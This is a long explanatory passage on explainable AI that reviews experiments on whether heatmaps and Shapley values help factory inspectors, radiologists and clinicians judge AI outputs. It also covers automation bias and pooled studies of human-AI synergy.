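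### Radiologists and lung lesions

In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States did a similar task online. Each examined 50 chest X-rays and decided whether each image showed any lung lesions, which are abnormal spots or masses, some of which are cancers. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw an AI score, and 52 also saw a heatmap. The table gives the results of both experiments as percentages.

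| Group | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found | Correct AI outputs followed | Wrong AI outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 88.6 | 82.0 | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 96.3 | 93.0 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Factory AI alone | 95.6 | 92.9 | – | – |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1 | 90.4 | 72.4 | 57.7 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 83.8 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 50.8 |
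| X-ray AI alone | 82.2 | 71.4 | – | – |

Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.3. All of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The groups with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, but radiologists without heatmaps reported lesions in about 32% of the X-rays that had none, compared with 23% for those with heatmaps.

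Whether the radiologists with heatmaps did better than the AI depends on how much a missed lesion matters. The AI made five errors on the 50 X-rays, while these radiologists averaged about ten. The radiologists still scored slightly higher on balanced accuracy, because it counts one missed lesion as heavily as about six false alarms. This weighting is reasonable because a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to another scan, but a hospital that gives more weight to false alarms could prefer the AI's results.

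The results for reliance are mixed. Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right, but they overruled 50.8% of its wrong outputs, while those without heatmaps overruled 57.7%. The AI was again wrong on only five images, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance. Still, the radiologists did not show the improvement seen in the factory workers. The figures also imply that radiologists with heatmaps accepted most of the AI's false alarms, though they caught at least two-thirds of the lesions it had missed.

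The reference image may explain much of the contrast. Good boards of one type look identical, so a factory worker could check a highlighted component against the same component on the faultless board. Healthy chests vary from person to person, so no single picture could show a radiologist whether a highlighted patch was a lesion or normal anatomy. Senoner and colleagues give this difference as their reason for repeating only the factory task with untrained people.

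Other differences may have mattered too. The factory AI was right on 97.5% of its images and the X-ray AI on 90%. The factory heatmap could mark a small flaw even when the overall score stayed above 90. Grad-CAM, by contrast, marks what counted towards the network's answer, so it may show nothing useful about a lesion the network overlooked. The two experiments differed in all these ways, so the results cannot show which difference was responsible.

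Senoner and colleagues also checked whether the X-ray heatmaps depended on the method used to produce them, Grad-CAM. Two other methods highlighted similar areas, with average correlations to the Grad-CAM heatmaps of 0.92 and 0.63. This agreement does not prove that the heatmaps showed what the model relied on, which matters most when the model is biased.

### Pointing to a place

Senoner and colleagues stress that a heatmap adds no information "from an AI perspective", because both groups see the same score. But it does show people where to look, and a plain arrow pointing to the suspected defect might have helped the workers just as much. If so, the experiment would support using heatmaps without showing that workers understood the AI any better or could predict when it would fail.

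The test with untrained people supports this reading. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them the Siemens photographs. Participants with no AI had a balanced accuracy of 72.4%, those with the score 81.4% and those with the score and heatmap 87.6%. The heatmap was therefore worth about six points to people who had no training in the job, almost as much as it was worth to experienced workers. Most of the benefit cannot have come from comparing the AI's reasons with expert knowledge. (Only 430 of the 861 people who started are in the analysis, because many dropped out, failed the tutorial or ran out of time.)

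Only the experienced workers did better than the AI alone. Even with heatmaps, the untrained participants scored eight points below it.

### Highlights in the wrong place

If heatmaps mainly direct people's attention, they should do harm when they point to the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) tested this in two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants looked at moulds of chocolate bars and decided whether any bar was faulty. They always saw the AI's decision, and for half the experiment they also saw highlights on the areas that had contributed to it.

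The highlights made people faster, and they reduced errors when the AI had found the fault and highlighted it correctly. When a highlight marked an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere, people did worse than without highlights. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the real fault less often, which may explain why they did worse. Individuals differed a great deal, so an average can hide that some people search carefully while others stop at the highlight.

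The Siemens result is also more favourable than many others. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps, also called saliency maps. Heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but quite commonly had no effect or made it worse. They helped less often in tasks about the image, such as finding a defect, than in tasks about the AI. The review counts and compares outcomes but does not estimate an average effect, which would require pooling the experiments' data.

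The review found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected whether heatmaps helped, while the heatmaps' features had surprisingly little influence. This makes it more plausible that the workers succeeded because their AI was more accurate than the radiologists', and less plausible that the difference in heatmap method was the reason. The review found only limited evidence about how participants affect the outcome, so it cannot settle how much the workers' experience mattered.

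A more recent experiment with experts gives weak evidence in favour of heatmaps. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), all the experts compared saw explanations in terms of concepts, which are features that people have names for, and could correct the concepts the model had detected. Those without heatmaps made the right decision 75% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps did so 81.7% of the time. The sample was small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if heatmaps had no effect. The experiment also differs from the Siemens one because the comparison group already had an explanation.

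Results in medical AI are similarly mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found positive outcomes in 76 of the 87 studies that compared people working with AI to people working without it, but explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty had both good and bad effects. Doctors can benefit from accurate advice from an AI even without an explanation.

### Sharing credit among measurements

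A heatmap suits a single image, but factories also record thousands of measurements. Engineers often use Shapley values, the idea behind the SHAP method, to find out which measurements influenced a prediction. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a way to divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together.

Suppose a model predicts a defect rate of 2% when it has neither of two sensor readings, 6% when it has only reading A, 4% when it has only reading B and 12% when it has both. Together the readings raise the prediction by 10 percentage points. If the model gets A first, A adds 4 points and B then adds 6. If it gets B first, B adds 2 points and A then adds 8. Over the two orders, A contributes an average of (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points and B an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points.

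The two shares add up to the 10 points that needed explaining. Removing one reading at a time, as occlusion does with patches of an image, would give a total of 14, because the prediction falls by 8 points without A and by 6 without B. This total is too high because both drops include the extra effect of having A and B together.

For any number of readings, the share of reading *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

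Here *F* is the full set of *N* readings, *S* is any group of readings that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is its size. *f*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the readings in *S* are known, so the square brackets contain what *j* adds to that group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of the readings in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. With two readings, each fraction is one half. The number of groups doubles with every extra reading, so software uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

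Like the pneumonia curves, these shares are based on correlations. If reading A rises only because a worn machine is in use, adjusting what A measures will not reduce the defects.

### Finding the machines that damaged chips

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (2022), Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel applied this method at a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The factory makes transistor chips in 200 steps and scraps those that fail a final electrical test. For each of 1,197 batches, its records included 3,614 measurements and the yield, the share of chips that passed.

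The model and the engineers did different parts of the work:

1. A model made of many decision trees learned to predict a batch's yield from the measurements. The researchers calculated the Shapley values for every batch and added up their sizes for each production step. Two steps stood out, one that implants impurities in the silicon and one that etches it.
2. The factory's engineers knew that nobody could set the measurements in these steps directly. They suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work, so the factory could change the machine.
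3. The researchers used the Shapley values again to compare the machines, three for implantation and four for etching, and picked the most promising one for each step.
4. The factory tested both choices on new chips.
5. Its experts then proposed physical causes. Two of the implantation machines were prone to particles that made chips fail, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the silicon.

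For the test, the factory split a batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips, into four equal groups. It treated them identically except in the two chosen steps, implantation and etching. To keep the real yields secret, the company reported them on a scale where 0 is the worst batch in the records and 100 the best. Wafers that went through a poor machine in both steps scored 38.2. A better implantation machine raised this to 50.6, a better etching machine to 85.7, and both to 86.0. Compared with the factory's past average, the group with both better machines had 21.7% less yield loss.

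The etching machine made most of the difference, although the Shapley values had ranked implantation as more important. Senoner and colleagues explain that the ranking also reflected how often the factory had used its poor machines. An attribution can help explain why past batches differed, but it doesn't show how much a particular change would improve results, so the factory needed the experiment to find out.

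The experiment was small, with one batch and six wafers in each group. It also compared the best machines with the worst, so the gap of almost 48 points is larger than the gain to expect for a typical batch. The figure of 21.7% is more realistic, but it compares six new wafers with older production.

Hitachi ABB then used the method on another chip and changed two etching steps that its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not identified. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. This comparison had no control group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed. *Augmented intelligence*, a 2023 World Economic Forum article by Senoner and Feuerriegel, describes targeted experiments and then a fall in losses of over 50%, but that figure matches the later rollout, not the controlled experiment. Both writers have argued for explainable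 AI in factories, and Senoner is chief executive of EthonAI.

Neither part of the study compared engineers who had the attributions with engineers who did not. The attributions helped by narrowing 200 steps to two, and once someone knew which two to examine, the pattern was visible without Shapley values. Among 240 batches that the researchers had kept out of the model's training, those made on both recommended machines had yields 22.7 points higher on average than the rest.

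Simpler models did this less well. A linear model picked out one measurement from the implantation step and none from the etching step. A single decision tree, which people can read directly, predicted yields almost as accurately as the model made of many trees, with an average error of 6.7 points instead of 6.2. This roughly fits Rudin's point that readable models often match black boxes in accuracy. But the tree showed no harm from an etching machine that did badly in the experiment, so it would have misled the engineers about that machine.

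Readable models have helped elsewhere in the industry. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a chip manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree, which they were comfortable interpreting. The developers used an accurate neural network to improve the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree highlighted certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Researchers are still looking for better attributions. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025) argues that methods based on Shapley values don't adequately account for the special characteristics of chip production.

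All these methods learn from differences in past production. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the same wrong temperature. This affects every product equally, so nothing in the records links the defects to the temperature. Engineers can find the fault only by changing the temperature.

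## Clinicians given explanations from a biased model

The X-ray AI in Senoner and colleagues' experiment made a few scattered mistakes. A systematically biased model makes the same mistake on every patient of a certain kind, as the pneumonia model would have done with asthma patients. In principle, doctors should be able to catch such a mistake if an explanation shows the false reason behind it. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, even when the pictures plainly showed that something was wrong.

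### A pneumonia score based on age

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each took an online survey of nine short case descriptions (vignettes) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct.

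The first two vignettes had no AI input and served as a baseline. In the next six, the clinicians also saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Three of the six used a sound model and three used a biased one, according to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The last vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The Hospitalist reports that the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each score and 231 to see the scores alone.

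The team built a separate biased model for each disease. For pneumonia, it trained a model to predict age and presented the output as a pneumonia score, so patients aged 80 or over scored high. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the resulting heatmaps. The bright areas lie outside the lungs, over bones whose low density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought such heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to notice them and disregard the scores.

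Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each kind of help:

| Model | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

A clinician making nine judgments about three patients would get six or seven right at the baseline rate, and about one fewer when shown the biased scores. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by about a fifth, raising accuracy by roughly two percentage points. This improvement was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, although the experiment could also have missed a small real benefit.

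Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent these errors. In the university's example, the patient had no pneumonia and the heatmap marked irrelevant areas, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Random assignment makes the comparison between heatmaps and no heatmaps fairly reliable. The comparison with the baseline is less reliable because the two vignettes without AI always came first.

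Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, and fewer than a third had used clinical decision-support software. Clinicians who do not expect bias have little reason to treat a collarbone highlighted on a heatmap as a warning. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that written explanations might work better than pictures. They also note that their participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and that other kinds of clinician might understand the heatmaps better. They did not test any of these suggestions, so training might help much less than they hope.

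The heatmaps in this example were faithful, since the model did respond to signs of age. The clinicians had accurate evidence of the flaw but didn't use it to predict that the score would be wrong.

### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues illustrated this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) with a heatmap for a patient whom an AI system had classed as having pneumonia. It covered a large part of one section of a lung. According to *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* in Communications of the ACM, the model could have responded to a cloudy patch in the airspaces, which would be a good reason for the classification, but the heatmap would look the same if it had responded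 to the outline of the heart, the shape of an artery, or a pixel texture produced by the X-ray equipment.

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that doctors fill this gap with the reason they would have used themselves. A doctor who knows that pneumonia clouds the lung sees a bright patch there on the heatmap and assumes that the model detected clouding. Similarly, a mycologist who sees a bright stem on the mushroom app's heatmap would think of ridges, although the app might have responded to soil on the stem. The flaw in Jabbour's model should have been easier to catch, because its heatmap marked places where no doctor would look for pneumonia.

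Similarly, Shapley values can identify an input that mattered to the model but not whether it mattered for a sound medical reason. Different methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and most users have no way to resolve the conflict. The Communications of the ACM article warns that users may choose the explanation that fits what they already believe.

### Testing heatmaps with random weights

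Some heatmaps are poor evidence of which parts of an image the model used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a test that replaces a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. If the heatmap barely changes, it reveals little about what the network learned.

The test has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for one image with the trained network.
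2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new heatmap for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer as well and make another heatmap. Continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original. One measure, rank correlation, puts the pixels in order of importance and compares the orders. It is 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

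In another version, the tester randomises a single layer and keeps the others as they were. Adebayo and colleagues explain the logic with a model that has only two inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how strongly the output responds to each input, so an explanation based on that response consists of the two weights. If training sets them to 3 and 0.5, the explanation should assign most of the importance to the first input. If random values of 0.2 and 1.1 then replace them, it should assign more importance to the second. An explanation that still favoured the first input could not be describing how the new model works.

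A related test trains one network on correct labels and another on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network cannot learn what a chanterelle looks like, so its heatmaps should differ clearly from the first network's.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did badly, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Both alter the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each part of the image. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unaltered did respond to random weights. Plain Grad-CAM, which produced the heatmaps for the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, does not alter the gradients.

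A heatmap can look convincing even when it fails the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. The outlines look sensible because they follow real objects, but they have nothing to do with the model's decision.

One problem with the test, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows, is that the result depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one model was trained to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good heatmap should mark the object its model needs. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. For most real images, however, nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be.

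Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Low similarity after randomisation shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, and they could still mark the wrong places. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* nevertheless treats low similarity as a sign that its heatmaps mark what the model uses. Planting a known flaw, as Jabbour's team did, is a stronger check because the researchers know what the heatmap should show.

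### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the benefits their supporters promise for decisions about individual patients: health workers' confidence in the system, transparent decisions and less bias. To help a patient, an explanation must let the doctor tell whether the prediction for that patient is sound. An explanation that highlights part of the lung does not show this, and a doctor who assumes the best possible reason for the highlight may trust the prediction more than before.

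They would rather rely on validation, which means testing a model on many patients, including patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. Validation measures the model's errors directly, so a hospital that tested Jabbour's age-based model on a few hundred patients over 80 would find many false alarms without looking at any heatmaps.

Babic and colleagues made a related argument, which HealthExec summarises in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They say after-the-fact explanations give people "ersatz understanding", because people come away with the false impression that they understand the black box better.

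The case for validation is strong when the test data can reveal the error. But tests at other hospitals would have confirmed the pneumonia model's asthma pattern if those hospitals treated asthma patients the same way. Validation can also miss a bias that affects a small group unless someone examines that group separately.

### Explanations for developers and auditors

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explainable AI against critics who doubt its methods. One good reply is that an explanation too vague for a doctor with one patient may still be useful to someone examining the whole model.

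*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, with no inputs selected beforehand. Closer examination showed that a visit from a priest was one of the strong predictors of death. The pattern was real, but the model's predictions could be wrong if the habits of priests or families changed, and doctors might then act too slowly or treat patients unnecessarily. The article also cites researchers who used heatmaps and other after-the-fact methods to look for misleading patterns in models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images.

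Unlike the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, developers and auditors are looking for faults and don't have a patient waiting. They can compare hundreds of heatmaps and, if most highlight the bones, check the model's accuracy by age. Even an incomplete explanation can be useful to them because it gives them a suspicion to test.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a talk in which Ghassemi said that explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. The remaining disagreement is about using explanations at the bedside. Jabbour takes a similar view to Ghassemi's of where to look for bias, and recommends validating a model carefully before hospitals start using it, with clinicians involved in its development.

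### Benefits by specialty

Explanations may still help some clinicians, especially those working outside their own specialty. Susanne Gaube's group in Germany gave chest X-rays with advice to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. For some X-rays, the advice included marks on the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the marks significantly improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses, while the radiologists improved only slightly. With marked images, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

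All the advice in that experiment was correct. The marks helped doctors see something that was really there, but the experiment could not show whether the marks would also have made wrong advice more persuasive.

The group's later study of brain scans did include wrong advice. The original abstract is *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) summarises the version published in The Lancet Digital Health. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including medical trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was wrong on a fifth of the scans.

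Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 85% of the time. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure combines the effects of the advice and the marks. It also excludes the scans on which the AI was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues found that the marks reduced under-reliance, which did more harm than over-reliance. That difference may partly reflect the study's design, since readers had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. But *Calibrating Reliance* found a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals across six kinds of diagnosis, from knee scans to heart tracings. The professionals, who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice,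 and ignoring it did more harm. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and AI advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points.

Two similar studies of skin cancer diagnosis differ on whether explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations added no significant improvement. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with advice and explanations. The average gain was significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same.

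Results were weaker for brain MRI scans, where 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review that includes this experiment, judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings do not show that heatmaps improve decisions, and the participants in Jabbour's experiment might have given high ratings too.

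In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten sonographers a model's estimates of fetal age from ultrasound images, with and without explanations. The effect of the explanations also varied among these clinicians, and some did worse with them than with the estimates alone. Ten participants are too few to show much about who benefits.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

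Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a 2026 MIT study of skin diseases. People without medical training tended to trust an AI's diagnosis even when it was wrong, while clinicians more often recognised the mistake. Digital Health Insights reports that explanations written by a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

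Radiologists can be badly misled in their own field, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it is called automation bias. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Khera and colleagues warned that the time pressure of clinical work would probably make it worse.

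Doctors may also fail to notice that a system has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked.

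Some of these physicians had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. In the final stage they got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others. Neely cautions that the study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

A system could also withhold its doubtful predictions, so that clinicians have fewer wrong ones to catch. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and AI models based on Jabbour's. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong ones, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital would not have those diagnoses in advance, so its system would have to estimate which predictions were likely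 to be wrong.

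## What dozens of experiments show when pooled

Some of these experiments favour explanations and others don't, and each covers one task, one AI and one group of people, so researchers have pooled dozens of them. On average, people with AI advice did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made little difference to these results. One reanalysis suggests that explanations work better when people also learn the right answer after each decision, but none of the experiments it covers tested that directly.

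### When a pair beats both of its members

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 85 right. A person answers each question first, then sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. The person corrects 9 of the AI's 15 errors but wrongly overrules 4 of its 85 right answers. The pair gets 85 + 9 − 4 = 90 right, which beats the AI alone because the person corrects more answers than they wrongly overrule.

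Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person. Suppose this person would have scored 80 alone:

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 69 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

With the AI's help, the person avoided 12 errors but made 2 new ones, so they gained 10 points. Someone who would have scored 92 alone could also end up at 90 if the AI's advice prevented 4 errors but caused 6 new ones. That pair would still score higher than the AI alone, but lower than the person alone.

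Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call each combination of first answer, AI answer and final answer a reliance pattern. They write it as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so 101 means that a person who was right overruled an AI that was wrong. Two patterns are missing from the table because they are rarer. In 001 and 110, the person and the AI agree but the final answer is different. If *n* is the number of cases with each pattern, the pair's lead over the AI is

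$$(n_{101} - n_{010}) + (n_{001} - n_{110})$$

and its lead over the person is

$$(n_{011} - n_{100}) + (n_{001} - n_{110})$$

Synergy means that both formulas give a result above zero. If people never change an answer the AI agrees with, the second bracket in each formula is zero. Synergy then requires the pair to correct the AI's wrong answers more often than it replaces a right AI answer with a wrong one, and the AI's advice to correct the person's errors more often than it misleads them. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

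A more accurate AI makes the first condition harder to meet. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair beats the AI if (1 − *q*)*c* is greater than *qs*, which is the same as

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

To improve on an AI that is right 85% of the time, people have to be more than about 5.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as likely. The Siemens workers with heatmaps needed a ratio of 39 and managed about 69, an unusual result.

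The formulas also reveal a gap in the proposal's chain of steps, because appropriate reliance may not lead to synergy. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance loosely. When the AI is right and the person was wrong, the person must switch to the AI's answer more often than not. When the AI is wrong and the person was right, the person must keep their own answer more often than not. Someone who switches to the AI's right answer 20 times and refuses it 10 times, then resists wrong advice 5 times and accepts it 3 times, meets both requirements. But this person ends with 5 fewer right answers than the AI, having corrected 5 of its mistakes and rejected 10 of its right answers. Perfect reliance would avoid this shortfall.

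### Clinicians and stronger AIs

Campagner and colleagues counted the reliance patterns in seven datasets from medical studies. In each study, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. The AI was real in the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions and simulated in the other five.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
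|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Possible bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

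Synergy appeared in the last three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who made more of its answers wrong than they corrected. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger AI discourages people from intervening, so its mistakes go uncorrected.

Their own counts suggest a different cause, which is that clinicians resisted good advice as well as bad. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer 59% of the time for heart tracings and 84% for knee scans. *Calibrating Reliance* found the same kind of under-reliance, perhaps partly in the same data, since it also covers knee scans and heart tracings.

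Arithmetic partly explains the trap. In the bleeding study, the clinicians were right and the AI wrong in 485 cases, while the AI was right and the clinicians wrong in 1,025. Clinicians who ignored the AI completely would therefore have counted as correcting 485 of its answers and spoiling 1,025. If the AI is less accurate than they are, people who keep to their own answers will correct more than they spoil. To do so with a more accurate AI, they have to defer to it often and in the right cases.

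There are also reasons for caution about the successes. The gain for spinal X-rays is large, but it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The study counts 288 decisions, far more than the 84 expected if each person judged each image once, so the same people probably judged the same images several times. In the colitis study, clinicians working with the AI gave 70 more correct answers out of 4,336 than clinicians alone. More than half of that lead came from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed and the clinician then changed the answer. A second look at the video might have prompted some of those changes even without an AI. The colorectal study is the most convincing. It used a real AI and 504 video clips, and clinicians working with the AI scored about three percentage points higher than clinicians alone.

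### Better than people, worse than the best

Seven studies are too few to show how common synergy is. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected every experiment they could find, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that reported how well people and AI did separately and together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, giving 370 comparisons. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

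They combined results from such different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group.

People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which puts the average assisted person above about 74% of unassisted people. They scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.39 to −0.07). The AI usually helped, but on the measures the researchers used, the stronger partner alone would have done better on average. The first figure may be too high, because tests suggested that journals had favoured studies in which AI improved on people's own performance.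 The same tests found no such bias in the comparison with the stronger partner.

Synergy averaged 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. This much larger collection of experiments shows the same pattern as the seven clinical cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of experiments by Cabrera's group, which used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Compared with the AI's own answers, people introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at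 a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. People who cannot recognise a fake review probably also cannot tell when the AI has misjudged one.

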